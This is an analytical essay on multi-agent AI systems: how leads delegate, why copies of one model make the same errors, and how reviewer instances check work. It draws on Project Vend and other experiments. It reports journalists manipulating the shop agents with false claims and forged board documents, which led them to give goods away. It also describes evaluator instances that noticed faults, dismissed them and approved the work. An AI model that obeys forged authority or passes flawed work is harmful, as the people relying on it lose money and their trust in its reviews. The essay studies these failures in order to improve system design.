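Anthropic suggests hard limits for developers who don't want to rely on instructions. Its toolkit for building agents has a spending limit in addition to the limits on layers and simultaneous workers described earlier. The spending limit also restrains a lead that repeatedly starts small batches of workers. Claude Code adds its own delegation instruction for Opus 5, but only if the developer uses Claude Code's standard system prompt. Two products built on the same model can therefore delegate differently, much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated differently when given different lists of workers.

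Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists no change in delegation between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 presumably still delegates readily. It lists delegation among the differences in Claude Fable 5.2. A rule that corrected Opus 4.7 by encouraging it to use workers could easily make Opus 5 worse, so developers should expect to revise such rules with each new model.

Anthropic says Claude is getting better at judging when to start a worker, and reports that having this option raised Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. That is much smaller than the 90.2% gain from 2025, though the two figures come from different tests. As a rule of thumb for Claude Code, Anthropic suggests considering workers when a job involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces of work.

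### Why copies of one model choose the same thing

A lead can start the right number of workers and still waste effort if they all do the same part. People given the same vague assignment often interpret it differently because they have different training and habits. Instances of one model share their training, so if they also get the same instructions, little else would make them choose differently.

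Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several cases of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could talk to each other and each had to make something impressive. Over half built ray tracers (programs that simulate light to draw images) or compilers that can compile themselves, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents asked to write short fiction with no subject given repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

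These agents were peers. No lead had divided the work among them, so the results don't measure how often workers under a lead overlap. The results do show what to expect if a lead starts several workers and lets them choose their own parts.

The branch names allow a rough calculation. Suppose each worker has a 60% chance of choosing the same option, as 18 out of 30 did, and chooses without knowing what the others do. The chance that at least two of n workers choose it is

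1 − 0.4ⁿ − n × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 36% for two workers, 65% for three and 91% for five. If a lead adds workers without dividing the job, most of the added workers will make the same most common choice. On average, three of the five workers would be doing the same thing.

A lead can prevent much of this overlap by giving each worker a different task, because then their context windows differ from the start. Short instructions such as "read papers from 2024" and "read papers from 2025" are enough to separate two searches. Two workers told only to "find the most important papers" would probably start with very similar searches.

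Letting the agents communicate isn't always enough, as the ray tracers and compilers show. Anthropic also gave groups of up to 80 agents a shared forum and asked them to build a text-based fantasy game. In one version, a "CEO" agent assigned work to the others, which is closer to having a lead. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

The models differed in how they handled shared code. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 changed the same files, then abandoned many of their changes because of conflicts. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 sets of changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Keeping workers in separate files effectively prevents conflicts, but it doesn't ensure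 that their parts fit together.

### A search with little overlap

Another of Anthropic's experiments seems to point the other way. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects in which to find security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each one was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the two methods found very different flaws:

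| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws also found by the other method | 12 | 12 |

Again there was no lead. The coordinating agents began with identical instructions, but built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which would be unlikely if most agents were repeating each other's searches. Requiring findings to be new may have helped, since an agent gained nothing by reporting a known flaw. The agents that built ray tracers had no such reason to avoid each other's ideas.

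The 12 shared findings are weaker evidence of variety than they seem. They make up only 5% of what the coordinating agents found, but 57% of what the independent agents found. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, so it isn't surprising that most of their findings were missing from the independent agents' shorter list. The figure also compares two methods, so it doesn't measure how often two agents in the same group examined the same code.

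The experiment also does not show that coordination made the search more efficient. The independent agents had instructions to look in the core parts of the projects, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside those parts. Within the core parts, Anthropic found that the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents' advantage came largely from being free to look elsewhere. Clear boundaries keep workers from repeating each other's searches, but if the lead draws them too narrowly, no worker searches the places left out.

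## A managing instance in Anthropic's office shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, the worker instance kept giving customers discounts the shop couldn't afford. Anthropic added a managing instance, the "CEO" agent, partly to stop the discounts. A large part of its job was refusing the worker's requests, which a lead that decides what to delegate seldom has to do.

### The shop without a manager

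In the first phase, in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had one instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over Slack. The shop lost money. When customers asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some items away for free. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests.

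### What the CEO could do

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Andon also split Claudius into parallel branches, because a single instance had to keep switching between customers' orders. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*, Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explain that each branch handled its own conversation and shared some memory with the others, so customers still seemed to be talking to one agent.

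The CEO, Seymour Cash, had a tool for giving Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. Seymour could also approve or refuse Claudius's financial decisions. In one message, it told Claudius, "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." According to Petersson, Andon had instructed Seymour very forcefully to put profit first.

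A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. It had its own tools for tasks such as placing a customer's image on a product.

### Eight approvals for every refusal

After Seymour took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

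Eight approvals for every refusal is an approval rate of 8/9, or about 89%. That looks like rubber-stamping, but a careful manager could have the same rate if most of the requests were reasonable. Suppose there were 900 requests, of which Seymour approved 800. The minimum number of bad approvals depends on how many of the 900 deserved a yes:

| Reasonable requests | Unreasonable requests | Unreasonable requests approved, at least |
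| -: | -: | -: |
| 800 | 100 | 0 |
| 450 | 450 | 350 |
| 180 | 720 | 620 |

Anthropic doesn't say which row is closest to the truth. If Claudius mostly asked on behalf of customers whose orders had gone wrong, Seymour may have been right to approve most requests. But even in the first row, Seymour could have approved every unreasonable request and refused a hundred reasonable ones.

The hundred refusals show that Seymour didn't approve every request. To find out whether its review was useful, someone would have to read a sample of the requests, mark each one as reasonable or not, and compare the approval rates for the two groups. If Seymour approved 89% of both, its decisions were no better than chance at separating reasonable requests from unreasonable ones.

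The approval step could also have reduced discounts even if the manager refused few requests. Claudius had to write a request and wait for an answer, and some customers may have given up. That would be a benefit of having a manager, but a form would provide it too.

The refunds and credits make the 80% figure less impressive. A discount costs the shop part of the price, while a refund costs it the whole price. Here is an invented example in which every item costs $10 and every discount is 20%:

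| | Before the CEO | After the CEO |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Discounts | 100 × $2 = $200 | 20 × $2 = $40 |
| Refunds | 10 × $10 = $100 | 30 × $10 = $300 |
| Total given up | $300 | $340 |

If discounts fell by 80% and refunds tripled, the shop could still have given up more money than before. Anthropic hasn't published the counts, so it's impossible to tell whether this happened. Some of the refunds were presumably owed to customers, and a shop with more orders will have more of these. Still, Anthropic says the profits "may have been in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

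### What the two agents agreed on

Individual decisions are better evidence of Seymour's judgement. In one case, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

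Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Few human shopkeepers would know about this law, so missing it was a forgivable mistake. But the terms were also bad business. If onions had cost $0.90 in January, the shop would have owed $100, and it charged nothing for taking this risk. The $0.65 was just the middle of one supplier's price range, and Seymour planned to get exact quotes afterwards. It's hard to see how an agent that insisted on 50% margins could approve these terms, but Seymour, the CEO, was writing them itself, so there was no other agent left to refuse them.

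Backlund describes how the two agents came to agree on smaller matters. Seymour was strict about margins at first, but when Claudius replied that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, they held the same view of whatever they were discussing.

Some nights Seymour and Claudius messaged each other until morning, and the topic drifted from snacks to what Seymour called "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". In that message, Seymour celebrated revenue going from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied that this was perfect. When Andon grouped all the agents' messages by similarity, one group was about religion, existence and transcendence. Petersson guesses that hours of conversation fill the context window with the agents' own words instead of outside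 information, and the models fall back on their trained habits. Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem by giving firmer instructions. The episodes wasted tokens, and neither agent offered much resistance when the other wrote nonsense.

Seymour's sums weren't entirely reliable either. A message about the quarter's priorities lists a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. On those figures the gap is $12,350.80, $63.55 more. The error is about half a percent and probably did no harm, and Seymour may have calculated the gap from a slightly later revenue figure. But a spreadsheet would have done the subtraction correctly, and Seymour was responsible for tracking the shop against its targets.

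The 50% rule may not have had much effect. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's sales charts show a margin of just over 40% on stress balls, the best-selling product, and a loss of 50% on each branded hat. The charts cover the whole project, so some of those sales may predate the rule.

### Other reasons the shop improved

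The Decoder reports that the shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October. Seymour's message about the revenue target is headed "Q3 Mission", so if the shop used calendar quarters, Seymour was already working as CEO by September. Adding a CEO evidently didn't immediately make the shop reliably profitable, though it may have helped later.

Too much else changed between the two phases to attribute the results to the CEO. Claudius ran on newer models and had revised instructions. It could see what the shop had paid for each item, keep records on customers and suppliers, and compare prices in a web browser. Anthropic had opened shops in New York and London, and its employees were getting tired of haggling. Anthropic says the phases weren't clearly separated, since it kept adjusting the system throughout. Any of these changes could have reduced discounts, and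 Anthropic partly credits better instructions for the reduction.

Anthropic did not run a shop without a CEO for comparison. With machines in three cities, it could have given Seymour authority in only one city, or applied the approval requirement only in alternate weeks. Either test would have been imperfect, because staff in different offices talk to each other, but it would have separated the CEO's effect from that of a new model.

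Anthropic says Seymour was lenient because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so shared many of its blind spots. The company had already warned after the first phase that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. It makes sense that a story that persuades one copy of Sonnet will often persuade another, and shared errors are a general problem when one instance reviews another.

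But Anthropic reports no trial with a different model as CEO, so the explanation is untested. Petersson suggests a somewhat different one, that both agents were helpful assistants "deep down", regardless of their instructions. Other companies also train their models to be helpful, so if helpfulness is the main cause, another company's model could easily have been just as lenient a CEO. A third possibility is that the long conversations made Seymour lenient, since it started out strict and gave way as they went on. In that case, a fresh instance of the same model might have done better if it had seen only the rules and the facts of one request.

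### Why procedures helped more than targets

Anthropic says required procedures were among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists give an organisation a kind of memory of past mistakes.

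If a customer wants a cube that costs the shop $60 and Claudius is about to quote $45, the required check puts the $60 into Claudius's context window before it replies. A target of 100 sales a week wouldn't give Claudius the cost, and if anything would encourage the $45 quote, because a low price makes the sale more likely. A target of no loss-making sales is more sensible, but Claudius can't meet it without knowing the cost.

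Unlike Seymour's approval, the check also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a customer deserves special treatment, a decision both agents were bad at. Customers can't change the supplier's price by complaining that the shop's price is unfair.

Anthropic says it "prompted" Claudius to make the checks, so Claudius could in principle have ignored them, unlike a limit enforced by software. Claudius also had better tools for checking than in the first phase, and the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the tools and how much from having to use them. One new tool created payment links, which let Claudius collect the money before ordering an item. This protects the shop against customers who don't pay, however persuasive they are.

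Clothius seems to have helped more than Seymour. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. T-shirt requests involve images, sizes and suppliers that have nothing to do with snacks, so the split fits Anthropic's advice elsewhere to divide work by context. Clothius could also do things that Claudius couldn't, whereas Seymour mostly gave second opinions on what Claudius was already doing.

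However, branded goods may be a better business than snacks. Staff wanted them, and nobody else was selling them in the office. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, and this was much easier after Andon bought a laser machine to engrave them. The comparison favours separate roles, but an agent with a profitable product will look successful even if the division of labour contributes little.

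The CEO in Anthropic's game-building experiment made little difference either.

### Forged authority

Claudius was easily confused about who was in charge. Before Seymour started work, Claudius held a staff vote on the new CEO's name. According to Petersson, one person's suggestion received 164,000 votes after that person convinced Claudius that Tim Cook had agreed to cast the votes of every Apple employee. Another person persuaded Claudius that the vote was for the job itself, and was elected CEO. Petersson says the winner resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

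*The Wall Street Journal* found a similar weakness in the CEO when Anthropic let the newspaper's reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. It refused to buy a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

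Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. After 140 messages, the investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another journalist convinced it that charging for goods was against the newspaper's policy. Prices stayed at zero, and Claudius ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation.

Seymour, the managing instance, ended the free offer. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's decision-making power and all for-profit sales. Wilkins says Seymour resisted at first and then gave way, after which Claudius made everything free again. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. The difference matters for judging Seymour, because resistance would mean it had at least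 some doubts. The result was the same in both accounts, and the shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks.

The journalists were trying to break the shop, so the losses are weak evidence of how it would do in an ordinary office. But the forgery exposes a problem that being stricter about discounts wouldn't fix, because a manager that obeys a board can still be fooled by a fake order from the board. Adding a CEO gave Long a new target and didn't close the route she had already used. The obvious remedy is to send board decisions only through a channel that customers can't write to, and to have software ignore any that arrive another way, so that Seymour doesn't have to judge whether a document looks genuine.

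The Decoder suggests that overly long chat histories may have kept Claudius from following its own rules. This could well have contributed, since 70 people produce a lot of text, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### When the manager got its own work

By the time of the 2026 podcast interview, Andon was running both agents on the latest Sonnet model, and the agents had divided the work differently. Seymour handled new projects, such as a plan to sell a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Backlund says Claudius quoted prices that were too low less often, so it had less need of a strict boss. The two agents apparently still shared a model, but they worked better together when the model improved and each had its own job, which is some evidence that the shared model doesn't fully explain the earlier failure.

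Seymour's instructions still didn't always take effect. In one exchange, it told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would handle the purchase. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message until the purchase had gone through. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius hadn't followed its instructions and said they would have to talk about Claudius's job. An instruction in Slack only works if the worker reads it in time, so Claudius wasn't really disobeying. A lock on the checkout would have stopped the purchase even if Claudius hadn't read the message.

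Andon has since moved on to full-size shops and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes each as having a lead agent that acts as a CEO, with other agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Like Clothius, these agents have separate tasks, which seems a sensible lesson to draw from the office shop. Lichtenberg doesn't report how often the lead refuses anything, so its approvals can't be compared with Seymour's.

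Andon also had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a conference, and about 25 journalists from *Fortune* tried to trick it. One used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead saying that a request had official approval. Vendo rejected it, which is a better result than Seymour's, but the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, which a model has other reasons to refuse. A forged order to give away crisps would be a closer test. Vendo did worse at keeping track of orders. With dozens arriving at once, it lost several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

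### Managing people

In two of Andon's businesses, the managing agent also has human staff. One of these agents, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They also started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's stranger purchases. The workers here knew something the manager didn't and told it, which neither Claudius nor Seymour did about the onions, but they could only complain after the eggs had arrived.

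Luna, which runs on Claude models, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that in its first four months Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. This is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than Seymour's 89%, because Luna plainly should have refused or postponed at least some of the requests. It also suggests that a manager can be lenient without sharing a model with its workers, since Luna's employees are people.

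The shop had lost $62,000 after those four months, but there's no reason to think leniency caused most of the loss. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for $30,000 of it if the rent came out of Luna's budget.

In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Luna recommended "parting ways" only after Andon asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

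Accounts of what Luna did before this differ. Entrepreneur says Luna's only response to 27 late arrivals by staff was some version of "no worries". Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* says the logs show repeated warnings and extra training for the dismissed employee over several months. In either case, Luna had a rule and the relevant facts but didn't act on them until someone asked.

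Petersson told reporters that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt, and that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. If he's right, stricter instructions would have been of limited help, because Luna wasn't checking the attendance policy when employees came in late. A scheduled task that compared each week's arrivals with the policy would have prompted Luna to consider the lateness in the first month, much as Claudius's price checks showed it the cost before each quote.

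## Whether leads and reviewing instances catch errors

Luna had an attendance policy and a record of who came in late, but didn't compare the two until someone asked. A lead is less likely to overlook a worker's answer, because the answer arrives in its context window and the job can't finish without it. The lead can accept the answer, challenge it by expressing doubt or substituting another answer, or give the task to another worker. Repeating the task takes about as much work as doing it the first time, and it catches an error only if the two answers differ and the lead picks the right one.

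Checking was a known weakness by 2025. In addition to the specification and coordination failures described earlier, Cemri and colleagues attributed about a fifth of failures to verification. That share probably understates how often checks failed, because when a bad specification spoils the final result, any check the system had also missed the error.

### What leads did with their workers' answers

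In the Bochum experiment, leads had no web access of their own. Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model label each lead's reaction to each answer. They counted any expression of doubt as a challenge, even if the lead then used the answer.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Leads challenged, out of all answers | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Leads challenged, out of correct answers | 0.3% | 0.2% |
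| Leads repeated the task, out of all answers | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Leads repeated the task, out of correct answers | 6.4% | 8.8% |

Leads almost never challenged a correct answer, but they seldom challenged anything. The challenge rate for wrong answers follows from these figures if one knows how many of the workers' answers were right:

rate for all answers = (share right × rate for right answers) + (share wrong × rate for wrong answers)

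The final accuracy under forced delegation, 77% before the cutoff and 66% after, is a rough stand-in for the share right. This gives

- before the cutoff: 2.6% = 0.77 × 0.3% + 0.23 × 10.3%
- after the cutoff: 3.2% = 0.66 × 0.2% + 0.34 × 9.0%

On this estimate, leads left about 90% of the wrong answers unchallenged. The stand-in isn't exact, because some final answers went wrong after the worker had reported correctly, and averages over several models don't combine perfectly. But even if workers were right 90% of the time, that share would still be at least 70%.

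When a lead did challenge an answer, the answer was wrong more than nine times in ten, by the same estimate. A developer could reasonably treat a lead's challenge as a strong warning, but couldn't assume an answer was correct because the lead hadn't challenged it.

Leads repeated correctly answered tasks about as often as tasks in general, so repetition had almost nothing to do with whether an answer was wrong. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b mostly repeated tasks, while Claude and Qwen mostly challenged answers. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of the tasks on older GDP figures, even though 97–98% of its final answers there were correct and it had made no mistakes on them as a single agent.

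Leads found errors hard to spot, which isn't surprising. A report such as "1913" contains nothing to check, and the models could answer almost no questions about facts after the cutoff without searching. They could answer about half of the items about earlier facts from memory, yet leads challenged wrong answers to those items at about the same low rate. One possible reason is that workers mostly make mistakes on items the model can't answer from memory, and the lead runs on the same model.

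Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that supporting sources would help a lead decide whether to trust an answer. The worker on *The Calamity Club* could have reported "1913, but this is a guess, and the search results keep mentioning a 2026 novel". That would have given the lead reason to doubt both the year and its assumption that the title was a film.

### What a copy of the worker can add

A separate reviewing instance has a similar difficulty if it runs on the worker's model. Suppose workers get 20% of answers wrong and a reviewer checks every answer. To keep things simple, suppose also that workers fix every error the reviewer notices, and that the reviewer never objects to a right answer. Then

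errors left = share of answers that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses

If a worker gets 20% of answers wrong, a reviewer that misses 30% of those errors leaves 6% of answers wrong. If the reviewer shares the worker's blind spot and misses 80% of the errors, 16% of answers are still wrong, and the user pays for a review in both cases.

The difference grows with more reviewers. Suppose the 80% arises because the model has the wrong idea about 71% of the errors, so that no copy will ever notice them, while the rest are slips, of which each copy misses 30%. The shares of answers that are still wrong are then:

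| Reviewers | None | One | Two | Very many |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Each misses 30%, independently | 20% | 6% | 1.8% | almost none |
| Copies with a shared blind spot | 20% | 16% | 14.8% | 14.3% |

A second copy lowers the error rate by barely one percentage point, and adding more copies never brings it below 14.3%. The same applies when a lead gives a task to a second worker. If both workers make the same mistake, the lead receives the same wrong year twice, which looks like confirmation.

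These rates are invented, but some models do miss this many errors. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of wrong plans, which would leave 14% of answers wrong in the example. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct plans. With 80% of answers correct, such a reviewer would needlessly send back correct answers amounting to over 40% of the total. Both models are small and old, and current ones should do better, but these results show why a reviewer's approval rate is not very informative on its own.

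### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the reviewer may not solve this, because different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

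The more accurate models agreed on more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewing model may miss a larger share of them.

Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but weak models can drag down a vote even without shared errors, so this is weaker evidence of shared errors than the 87%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random would do about as well if each question had four options, so this figure isn't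 evidence of useful variety.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. That affects people too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

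These studies all measure how models answer questions, but checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model that would have made a mistake itself may still notice it in someone else's work, particularly if it has a reason to look for mistakes.

### An experiment with planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) directly measured how well reviewers catch errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviewers then listed the faults they found.

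Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. If these rates applied to the example above, the same-model pair would leave about 11% of answers wrong and the mixed pair about 9%, compared with 6% for a single reviewer that misses only 30% of errors.

The extra 14 points may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did about as well as the mixed pair (Song found no significant difference). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, scored no higher than the model that wrote the work. A developer whose work is written by a strong model would probably do better to have another instance of that model review it than a weaker outside model.

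Two reviews by the same model also overlapped less than the shared blind spot in the example implies. Both reviews found about 52% of the planted errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. A second review by the same model therefore finds some new errors, though probably fewer than a review by an equally capable different model would.

Song reports weaknesses in the experiment. The session that ran the same-model reviews transcribed them, so the records contain no raw output from the model. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining records may be fine, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

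### What a fresh context does and doesn't fix

A model reviewing its own work can miss errors because it is too lenient or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. Removing the conversation in which it wrote the work from its context may correct the leniency but can't supply the missing knowledge.

There is good evidence that models judge their own work too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote software repairs and then rated whether the repairs were correct. They rated their own incorrect code too highly, and more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. A reviewer that receives the code as somebody else's work should avoid some of this bias.

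In Song's data, however, reviewers did little better in a new session (an F1 score of 28.6%) than in the session that had produced the work (27.1%), and the difference could easily be chance. The new session also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new session. Yan reported that Cognition's reviewer worked best without the writer's context. Song found something similar for the two Gemini models, whose scores rose by 2 to 3 points when they didn't see the requirements, but GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

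How well a same-model check works also depends on the model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), small Qwen models judged their own answers fairly well, and the larger one did better. A DeepSeek model about the same size as the larger Qwen did much worse. A check that worked with one model may therefore not work with its replacement, even if the replacement gives better answers.

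### Anthropic's tests of trust between peers

In August 2026 Anthropic published two tests of how agents treat information from other agents. Both tests used peer agents with no lead, so they are only indirectly relevant to delegation.

In the lie-detection test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic didn't warn the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but false reports would eventually contradict honest ones. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

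Like that agent, a lead depends on reports about things it can't see. A lead that follows Anthropic's advice gives each worker a separate part of the job. This prevents duplicate searches, but it also means the reports don't overlap and can't contradict each other, so the lead lacks the kind of evidence that exposed the lying scout. If one part of a job matters much more than the rest, a lead could give it to two workers and compare their answers. GPT-5's repeats in Bochum were a poor version of this because they targeted answers that were mostly right already.

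The other test measured whether agents can pool what they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, and each of the decisive facts was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in 17–36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because agents didn't mention the decisive facts or weren't persuaded by them.

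This is fairly encouraging for leads, since a lead that receives every worker's findings is close to being the single agent with all the facts. The workers still have to report the fact that turns out to matter, and the lead has to give it enough weight. The lead may not do so, since combining results was the weakest of the three skills *SwarmBench* measured in leads.

Anthropic points out that no single level of suspicion fixes both problems. An agent that doubts everyone will catch more liars, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who knows something the others don't. A lead has the same difficulty when one worker's report differs from the rest, and usually needs to see that worker's source to resolve it.

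### Naming one agent CEO

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a CEO agent made little difference. The CEO's role was to assign work, and Anthropic doesn't mention any duty to test the game or power to reject it. The experiment suggests that giving an agent the title of CEO achieves little by itself, but it is weak evidence about whether a manager can catch errors.

In another version of the experiment, the instructions called for a team of play testers, but the games had the same faults as the others. They didn't run at human speed, and people couldn't make sense of their interfaces. An agent takes in a screen of text almost at once, so a game that moves too fast for people may seem fine to every agent that tests it. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened. If it did, adding more agents to the testing team would not have helped, but a single human player would have noticed the problem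 quickly.

### Reviewers that can send work back

Anthropic nevertheless recommends reviewing instances for the right jobs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a *generator-verifier* loop, which it calls one of the most widely deployed patterns:

1. One instance, the generator, produces a first version.
2. Another, the verifier, checks it against the requirements and either accepts it or rejects it with feedback.
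3. After a rejection, the generator revises the work and the verifier checks it again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the work or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.

In Anthropic's example, the generator writes replies to customers' support requests. The verifier checks each reply against the company's product documentation and tone guidelines, and checks that it answers every question the customer asked. If a reply says that a feature belongs to the cheaper plan when it belongs to the expensive one, the verifier can identify that specific mistake.

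Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is "good" will approve it without real scrutiny, which gives "the illusion of quality control without the substance". It adds that the loop between generator and verifier depends on checking being easier than producing, which may not hold for creative work. If the generator can't act on the feedback, the two will repeat the loop without progress until they reach the iteration limit. Anthropic advises having a fallback, such as passing the job to a person or returning the best attempt with a warning.

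### An evaluator that excused what it found

Anthropic's account of its harness (the software and instructions around a model) for long-running coding work describes how lenient a verifier can be. One instance planned an application, another built it, and a third evaluated it.

Agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator instance was still lenient, but the engineer found it much easier to make that instance sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then decided they weren't a big deal and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs.

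This differs from what happened in Bochum, where leads seem not to have noticed most errors. The evaluator had noticed, so better knowledge of the subject wouldn't have helped. The engineer made several changes:

- He read the evaluator's logs, found decisions he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds.
- The builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" meant before each stage of the work. The stage that built a level editor for games had 27 criteria.
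- The evaluator used the running application through a browser, as a customer would, instead of only reading the code.
- Each grade had a minimum. If the work fell below any one of them, that stage failed.

The minimum grades prevent the evaluator from deciding that excellent design makes up for a feature that doesn't work, though the evaluator can still give too high a grade.

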